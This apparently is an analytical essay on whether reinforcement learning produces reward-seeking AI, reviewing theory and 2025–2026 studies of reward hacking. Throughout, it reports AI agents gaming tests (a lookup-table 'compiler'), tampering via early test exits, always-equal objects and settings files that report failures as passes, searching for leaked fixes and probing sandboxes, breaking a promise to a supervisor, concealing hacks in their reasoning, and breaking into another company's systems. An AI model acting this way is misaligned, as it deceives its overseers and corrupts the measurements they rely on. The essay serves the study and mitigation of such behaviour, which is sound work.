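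A planner will try to press its reward button only if it predicts a high value for doing so. That prediction could be wrong, as one was in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found that the part of the network that predicted reward had learned to assign high value to a location, while the part that chose actions had learned to move right. But a planner that has seen tampering produce high reward, or can infer that it would, has a strong reason to choose it.

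A model-free method can also produce a network that follows reward. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, only one of which gives reward, and the rewarded lever sometimes changes. A network without memory keeps pulling the lever that was rewarded during training. A network that remembers its recent rewards can learn to switch after several failures, and it can still switch once its parameters are fixed. Cohen's agent, which used the score to work out the aim of unfamiliar video games, is a more advanced case. The lever example shows that the outer training method doesn't determine whether the trained network responds to reward. It doesn't show that a network would abandon its task for reward, because pulling the rewarded lever is its task.

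### The common factor across tasks

Turner himself mentions one way broad training could favour reward-seeking. If an agent learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, thinking about reward might help with both tasks and so be reinforced in both, while its skill at mazes is reinforced only in mazes.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that each success multiplies the strength of whatever contributed to it by $e^{0.02}$, and that reasoning about reward starts with one millionth of the strength of a habit suited to one task. After 1,000 successes at a single task, both have grown by the same factor, so reasoning about reward is still one millionth as strong. If the successes are instead spread evenly over 100 tasks, each habit contributes to only ten of them, and reasoning about reward becomes about 400 times as strong as any one habit. This calculation favours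 reasoning about reward by assuming that it contributes to every success from the start.

*Physics of RL* reports a scaling law from a mathematical toy model of this process. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more diverse training must be for it to dominate. The relationship is roughly a power law, so each tenfold fall in the starting probability multiplies the required diversity by about the same factor. This is a hypothesis about real training, since nobody measured it in a large model.

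Varied tasks have more in common than reward. An agent trained to follow instructions could also succeed at mazes and sonnets by trying to do what its user asked. Broad training therefore favours a general motive over many narrow ones, but it favours reward-seeking over helpfulness only where the two lead to different scores.

### Reward-seekers and related motives

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, combine much of this into one method of prediction. They ask which actions a motive would cause, and how far those actions would lead training to give the motive more influence over the system. They identify three families that can do as well as possible by this standard:

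- Fitness-seekers want influence over the deployed system's behaviour, or something that directly causes it, such as reward.
- Schemers want something that such influence would help them to get, such as power in the long run.
- Mixtures of narrower motives may each suit some tasks and together earn the highest reward.

The model also distinguishes forms of tampering that can look alike. An agent that raises the number in a log file, but not the number the training algorithm uses, gains no influence, so training does not favour that behaviour. If the agent can raise the logged number only by passing tests, training favours the motive to raise it.

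Performance in training cannot show which family a system belongs to. Simplicity may favour a single motive that applies everywhere, while the large number of possible long-term goals could favour schemers. However, a schemer's reasoning about when to stop pursuing reward would go unused in training and might disappear, leaving an ordinary reward-seeker. Mallen and Shlegeris also take seriously Turner's picture, in which an agent that learns early on that a crude trick gets punished may never try a subtler one that would earn reward. A model based only on final scores would then predict little. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the model leaves out how an advanced system's motives might change as it reflects on them.

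Designers could look for reward-seekers with what Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls an honest test. They give the system real control over its own training in an isolated setting, tell it the truth about this, and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The motives discussed here suggest different responses:

| What the system wants | Expected response |
|---|---|
| Reward in the present episode | Takes the maximum reward, even if this prevents its deployment |
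| Influence after deployment | Behaves well to avoid being removed |
| A long-term goal that requires influence | Behaves well for the same reason |
| Clean streets, like Turner's robot | Leaves the reward alone, but may protect its goal from change |

Good behaviour in the test therefore does not show that a system is safe. A reward-seeker might also doubt that the offer was real. Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, warns that training against bad results could teach the reward-seeker to doubt more, or replace it with a system that seeks influence and hides this better. The group's later piece, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, describes current models' misalignment as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking.

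### What the dispute means for the designs

Current-reward-function optimisation, value learning and counterfactual rewards all change what an agent is supposed to maximise. If designers write the new objective into a planner, it directly governs the planner's choices, and Turner's argument doesn't apply. If they use it as the reward for training a network, the network may learn some other goal. A causal influence diagram can still show whether training would favour tampering, but not which goal the network learns.

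Whether agents pursue reward matters less for decoupled approval and MONA, because they change which actions training reinforces, and this is useful even if an agent never thinks about reward. Metoyer's agents kept using a tampering action although they could have received more reward by also finishing the task, which fits Turner's account of reinforced habits better than deliberate pursuit of the highest reward. But if an agent does pursue reward, preventing training from reinforcing tampering may not be enough, since the agent could tamper the first time it found a way to increase its reward by doing so.

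Turner concludes that designers should stop searching for an objective that is safe to maximise and instead consider which thoughts each reward will strengthen. But an agent of the kind he describes might still tamper. Pope says the robot would probably want to control the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values in ways it would not endorse. That would be feedback tampering, with the same motive that led one agent in the rocks-and-diamonds grid to walk around its user.

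### An observation that would tell the views apart

A model that aims to help its user and one that aims for a high score behave alike as long as the score rewards helping. Researchers can tell them apart by changing what a model believes about the score. Trying to change this belief through a prompt is unreliable, because a capable model may recognise the test and respond as it thinks the testers would like.

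Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore trained models on invented articles, memos and transcripts that present a false claim as true. In one version, the documents say that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewards one style of Python code and that users prefer another. A second copy of the model learns the reverse. If $R$ is the share of programs written in the first style, the measure is

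$$R(\text{grader likes it, users don't}) - R(\text{users like it, grader doesn't}).$$

A positive number means the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. It matters that these preferences are opposed, because a model that learned only what the grader liked might infer that users liked it too.

They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more, whether it was set against the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Preferences between the other three changed much less. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but results on some other tests were mixed.

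Another test asked the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish its task. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Saved version | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version did what the grader rewarded. A model that aimed only to finish the task would have broken its promise in both columns, and one that aimed only to do what its developers wanted would have broken it more often in the second column than in the first. The result is therefore evidence against the view that reinforcement learning does not teach a model to aim for what gets rewarded.

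Part of the result may have other explanations. Later models may recall the documents better, although Højmark and colleagues checked this and several other explanations and found none sufficient. The documents could also make one party more persuasive in ways unrelated to reward. In one sample, graders treat a coding style as a sign of expertise, which a model could take as advice on writing good code. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one each to please the grader, the user and the leadership. The method identified the right party on short Python problems, but on three other tests the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

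The measure is also broader than Turner's definition. It counts a model that seeks approval only to protect some other goal, and the model has no chance to earn reward by abandoning the task. A closer test could use the same two-copy method with documents about a file that stores the score. One copy would learn that writing to the file earns full marks even if the task is unfinished, while the other would learn that the grader ignores the file. Both would learn that users want the task done and the file left alone.

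If Turner is right, both copies should do the task and leave the file alone, even later in training. If the model has become a reward-seeker, the first copy should write to the file and skip the task. Researchers could then teach another pair of copies that nobody will use the score for training. A model that wants a high score for its own sake would still write to the file, while one that seeks reward only to protect its goals from training would have no reason to.

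## What have tests of language models found?

Between late 2025 and late 2026, several groups tested how often language models get a high score without doing the task. They call this cheating or reward hacking, and their figures mix gaming, tampering and ordinary mistakes. For a coding agent, the reward process is usually a set of tests and a program that runs them and reports the result. An agent is gaming this process if it looks up the answer or writes a program that works only on the tests, and tampering with it if it alters the tests or the report.

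### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting followed their lemma about tampering with a simple training experiment. They used two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each model trained under three conditions:

- In the control condition, the reward was the answer's true score.
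- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the true score.
- In the self-grading condition, the model's grade was the reward.

The honest and self-grading conditions used the same prompt, so any difference between them comes from connecting the grade to the reward.

When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while the true score stayed near 0.05. The true score was about 0.20 in the control condition, so self-grading also made the summaries worse. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average true score. For summaries, inflation was 0.92 with self-grading and 0.55 in the honest condition. For film reviews, it was about 0.20 with self-grading and close to zero or negative in the honest condition.

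The self-grading result is tampering, because the designers would have to rely on honest grades and training made the grades dishonest. But the experimenters set up the way to get the reward, as with the rats and their levers, and the model didn't have to understand that its grade was its reward.

The inflation of 0.55 is neither gaming nor tampering, since the model gained nothing from a high grade. Some of it may come from how Africa and Ting scored the summaries. They compared each summary's wording with that of a reference summary, so a sensible summary in different words would get a low score. If such a summary scores 0.20 and the model gives it 0.75, the model looks overconfident by 0.55 even if a human reader would agree with its grade.

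Mistral still reached an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades, so tampering did not always stop a model from doing the task. Africa and Ting conclude that, in models of this size, disconnecting the grade from the reward removes the immediate incentive to inflate it. They warn that a model with a better understanding of its situation might inflate its grades anyway, for example to influence whether its developers deploy it.

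### Programs that pass only the visible tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. The smallest was a reader for a common data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, and the largest an operating-system kernel, at about 110,000. The agents could run a set of visible tests that checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked the same features in combination, such as a database query that joins two tables, groups the rows and filters the result. The written specification required these combinations, so a program that met it would pass both sets. The measure of reward hacking is the difference between the two pass rates:

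$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}.$$

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, but the gap grew with the size of the task. At the 90th percentile of runs, the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

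The most striking case came from a task to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. One agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a table, and submitted a "compiler" that looked up the answers. The same run had already produced a real one:

| Submission | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
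| Real compiler, 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| Lookup table, 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% |

The two sets of tests rank the submissions in opposite order, so they fit Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable pair of reward functions. This is gaming rather than tampering, because the tests ran unchanged and received the program's real output. A separate search program, not the agent, chose between the submissions. It kept whichever candidate scored highest on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

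Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed when combined. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from joining two tables. Zhao and colleagues count such failures in the gap between visible and hidden test results but do not consider them deliberate. A human programmer who had tested each feature separately could make the same mistake, so it seems better not to call it gaming or tampering.

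This distinction helps explain conflicting results about capability. Weaker models had larger gaps in this benchmark. But more capable models generally cheated more in an experiment, described by the US standards agency NIST, in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made tasks impossible to pass honestly. A weak model can fail hidden tests simply because it can't build the program, whereas passing an impossible task requires enough skill to find a way to cheat.

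When Zhao and colleagues made the visible tests more thorough by adding tests of combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the compiler task, and barely changed on several others. The added tests helped where the agent could do the work but had lacked a reason to do it.

### Searching for a published fix

Training tasks for coding agents often come from public software projects. The designers take a project as it was before somebody fixed a bug, ask the agent to fix the bug, and check the agent's work with tests that the real fix passes. If they forget to delete the project's later history, the agent can find the real fix there.

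*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether models look for such a leak when there isn't one. Gui took 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, removed all later history and blocked the network. The agents could read files but not change them. Nine models attempted each task three times.

Nearly every model searched for the answer at some point. A model typically tried to solve the problem first, then looked for later versions of the project, then for deleted data in the version-control system, and finally for a newer copy elsewhere on the machine. In one run, a model reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the files. The exception, Claude Opus 4.8, made only one search that matched any of the patterns, and Gui regards that search as normal engineering for the task.

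Searches were concentrated on what Gui calls the hardest tasks. He measures difficulty by how much a model's reward varies between attempts. A task that every model always fails would have low variance, as would one that every model always solves, so the result is about tasks that a model solves only some of the time.

If a search had succeeded, the agent would have been gaming. It could not have tampered, because it had no write access and couldn't reach the tests. Some of the searches may not even count as cheating. The instructions, as Gui describes them, tell the model to act as a coding agent and don't forbid it to look for an existing fix, and a programmer who wanted working code might well check whether someone had already written it. It is harder to excuse the searches that probed the limits of the sandbox, the sealed environment in which the agent ran, in this way.

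### Why the published rates disagree

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built *CheatBench* (2026) to compare current models across mathematics, coding, professional work and other fields. According to Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026), each scenario contains bait that could lead the model to a finished answer, and the instructions don't expressly forbid using it. At launch, the rate of attempted cheating ranged from 48.2% for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5% for xAI's Grok 4.6.

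The security company Gray Swan published much lower rates for some models. Its rates range from 0.8% to 62.8%, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* and Fakti.bg. The table lists these alongside the rates from the other benchmark's launch and the later rates in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

| Model family | *CheatBench* | Gray Swan |
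|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| OpenAI's Astra | 48.2% (launch version) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Grok | 81.5% (Grok 4.6), later 78% (version not given) | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |
| Gemini | 75% (version not given) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different models. Only the Claude Opus 5.5 row clearly has the same model in both columns, with rates of 11% and 4.1%. The benchmark may also have changed. 24tv.ua lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 among the models at the launch, when no model scored below 48.2%, but IT Brew later gives it 39%. Unless one of the reports is wrong, the model's rate fell by at least nine points.

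An average also depends on the mix of tasks. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of certain game tasks and 100% of knowledge-work tasks, Infobae reports. Its average would be 52.5% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, but 14.5% on one with nine game tasks for every knowledge-work task. Gray Swan's lowest rate, 0.8%, covers 25 scenarios, but neither UA.News nor Fakti.bg describes them, so it is unclear whether they test gaming, tampering or both. One scenario out of 25 would be 4%, so the 0.8% must come from repeated runs or partial scores.

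Testers also define cheating differently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. By that standard, a model that took bait it hadn't been forbidden to take might not count as cheating. AISI uses an automated monitor to find cheating, and because the monitor can miss cases, AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. Every model it tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

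*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), published by the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. When given no instruction about cheating, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. The rate of passing by cheating was therefore about 15% or 37.1%, depending on whether it is measured as a share of all attempts or of passes. Earlier audits of these tasks had found far less cheating, including one by NIST that found it in 0.3% of the logs.

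The low rates don't establish that a model is safe. *CheatBench* points out that a low score shows only that the agent did not take the opportunities planted in the test. A high rate, such as 80%, does not mean that a model would alter its grader in 80% of tasks, because most of what these benchmarks are known to measure is gaming.

### How cheating distorts a measurement

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's "time horizon". This is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR does not regard these figures as robust.

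The choice can matter a lot. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 30 hours. It succeeds without cheating in three, fails in three and cheats in four.

| How to treat the four cheated attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As failures | 3 of 10, or 30% |
| Leave them out | 3 of 6, or 50% |
| As successes | 7 of 10, or 70% |

Depending on how cheating is scored, 30-hour tasks lie beyond the model's time horizon, exactly at it, or within it. If the model cheats mostly on long tasks, counting cheats as successes can keep its success rate above half for tasks far longer than any it can do honestly. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks if it had kept trying.

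Gaming is a problem even if it harms nobody, because developers and governments use such measurements to decide which safeguards a model needs, and here the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest.

### Tampering that passes between agents

There is less evidence about tampering, but it includes cases other than self-grading. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark with planted shortcuts, reviews earlier cases in which models altered the software that evaluated them. It also cites a benchmark by Atinafu and Cohen in which agents manipulated the evaluator in about half the episodes.

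Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied how agents learn to tamper and whether others copy them. They trained four small open models on programming problems, using a test program with three known weaknesses. A submission could make the tests stop early and report success, return an object that compared as equal to any expected answer, or add a settings file that reported failures as passes. The researchers confirmed a hack only if the code contained one of these tricks, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter check that the tricks couldn't bypass.

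All three tricks are tampering, because the false object gives the tests wrong information about the answer and the other two change the verdict. The models learned about the weaknesses either from their prompt or from documents the researchers had added to their earlier training, and reinforcement learning then taught them to use the tricks. Many models also left the hack out of their written reasoning or presented it as legitimate. This happened in about 30% of hacks by the two Qwen models that had learned from documents, and in nearly all hacks by the Llama and Gemma models, although the reward did not favour concealment.

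The team then gave other agents some of these programs as examples. The examples solved different problems, and the new agents had not been through the hacking training. With ten examples, these shares of the new agents' submissions were confirmed hacks:

| New agent's model | After examples with the settings file | After examples that stop the tests early |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
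| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that the settings file spreads more easily because it looks like an ordinary part of a test setup, while a command to stop the program looks out of place. GPT-5.5's near-zero rate shows that a capable model doesn't have to copy the trick. Some weaker models also had near-zero rates, perhaps because they could not recognise or reproduce it.

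A hack can outlive the agent that introduced it. Suppose each agent learns from $k$ programs that passed the tests, and a small share $x$ of the available programs are hacks. The chance of seeing one hack is then about $kx$. If an agent that sees one copies it with probability $\theta$, and agents otherwise pass the tests with probability $u$, the share of hacks among the next round's passing programs is about

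$$x_{\text{next}} \approx \frac{k\theta}{u}\, x.$$

With five examples and a 5% chance of copying, the share of hacks falls to about a third of its previous value each round if agents pass 80% of the time without hacks. If they pass only 10% of the time, it grows to two and a half times its previous value. This fits the experiment, in which honest programs generally diluted the hacks across all tasks, but hacks on hard tasks persisted in several chains of agents. In one chain they became more common, and the comments justifying them became more persuasive.

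### What were the agents after?

In most of these tests, the model receives no reward and its parameters are fixed, so nothing reinforces its behaviour. A model that opens a file of answers may be aiming for a score it wrongly expects, trying to finish the task by any available means, or repeating a habit from training.

Gui argues that models search project histories out of habit, having learned to do so in training environments that leaked the fix, and that they continue when the leak is gone. This is plausible, but he observed only finished models and did not train one with leaks and another without. Hu and colleagues showed that training can teach such tricks. However, their new agents copied hacks without having been rewarded for them, so the copying is not evidence that they wanted reward.

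Ignorance of the rules does not explain every case. Infobae describes a Claude Opus model that had failed seven times to design a protein and then found a file of another agent's designs. The model wrote that it should not look at or copy them because that would be wrong, but its next action was to read the file. Reading the file is equally consistent with aiming for a good score and with aiming to deliver a protein.

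The strictest prompt in Kouremetis's study included a list of prohibited behaviour and a warning that cheating would mean automatic failure. It cut what he calls cheat propensity from 33.0% to 8.5%. This drop doesn't reveal the motive behind it, because such a warning should reduce cheating both in a model that aims to follow its instructions and in one that aims only for a high score. Højmark and colleagues designed their contrasting documents to separate these motives.

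In the most serious incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder describes this as an attempt to get a benchmark's solution. But METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning, concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

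If METR is right, the incident doesn't fit neatly under gaming or tampering, because learning how a scorer works could help an agent to satisfy it, exploit a flaw in it or alter it. The agents' interest in the scorer suggests that they cared about the score. It doesn't show that they would have chosen the score over the task, since an agent in an evaluation may not distinguish a high score from a completed task.

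### Remedies tried so far

Telling a model not to cheat is the simplest remedy, but it does not always work. In Kouremetis's study, eight models still had passes that involved cheating under the strictest prompt, and four models cheated more after a warning. Cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the evaluation's infrastructure, so banning one method can lead a model to use a more intrusive one.

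A prohibition works less well if training then rewards breaking it. Hu and colleagues tried prompts that ranged from requesting hacks to forbidding them. Forbidding hacks delayed and reduced hacking, but all four models still learned to hack, and they often hid or disguised it in their reasoning. When asked, one model could still identify the tricks as reward hacks, but it described its own use of them as a way of preventing reward hacking.

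*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reported that a model that learned to exploit its training environments also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. Inoculation prompting addresses this side effect by telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model still learned the exploits when the prompt allowed them, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. A likely reason is that exploiting a test with permission does not teach the model to act against its instructions.

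Inoculation does not fix the reward, and it leaves the model able to exploit tests. Designers also have to expect the hacking, because they must permit it in the prompt before training rewards it. The method is most useful when they know some loopholes will remain.

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, left the training alone and changed the model's internal activity while it worked. They compared activity in passages where Qwen3.5-27B was hacking with activity where it declined to. The difference gives a direction $v$ in the space of possible activity. If $h_t$ is the activity at word fragment $t$, its component along that direction is $p_t = v \cdot h_t$. The method, called capping, sets a limit $\tau$ and replaces the activity with

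$$h_t - \max(0,\, p_t - \tau)\, v.$$

With a limit of 2, a component of 5 becomes 2, and a component of 1 stays at 1. The method therefore changes the model's activity only when that activity points strongly towards hacking.

They tested this on programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that a model could pass only by hacking. Some hacks hard-coded the wrong answers, which is gaming, and others could edit the tests, which is tampering. Without any remedy, the model hacked 27% of these problems and solved 75% of the ordinary versions. Capping reduced hacking to 3% or less without a significant loss of ability. They also tried adding a fixed direction at every step, which they found by optimisation instead of by comparing passages. This reduced hacking to 0%, and the model solved 82% of the ordinary problems.

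Putting written principles against reward hacking in the prompt worked almost as well as steering, with a hacking rate of 2%. Meek and colleagues expect such prompts to lose their effect in long tasks and among many agents with conflicting instructions, where steering might keep working longer. Their main comparison covers only one model and one set of programming tasks, so this advantage is still a prediction. Steering with the same directions also reduced hacking on questions outside programming, after the researchers adjusted the limits.

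Developers can also check the finished work, which doesn't require knowing what happens inside the model. Hu and colleagues found that fewer hacks got through when the coding agent or a separate agent reviewed the code, though the separate reviewers also rejected some correct programs. Training an agent to satisfy its reviewer also gives it a reason to mislead the reviewer. Meek and colleagues avoided the corresponding problem with their monitor by never training the model against it.
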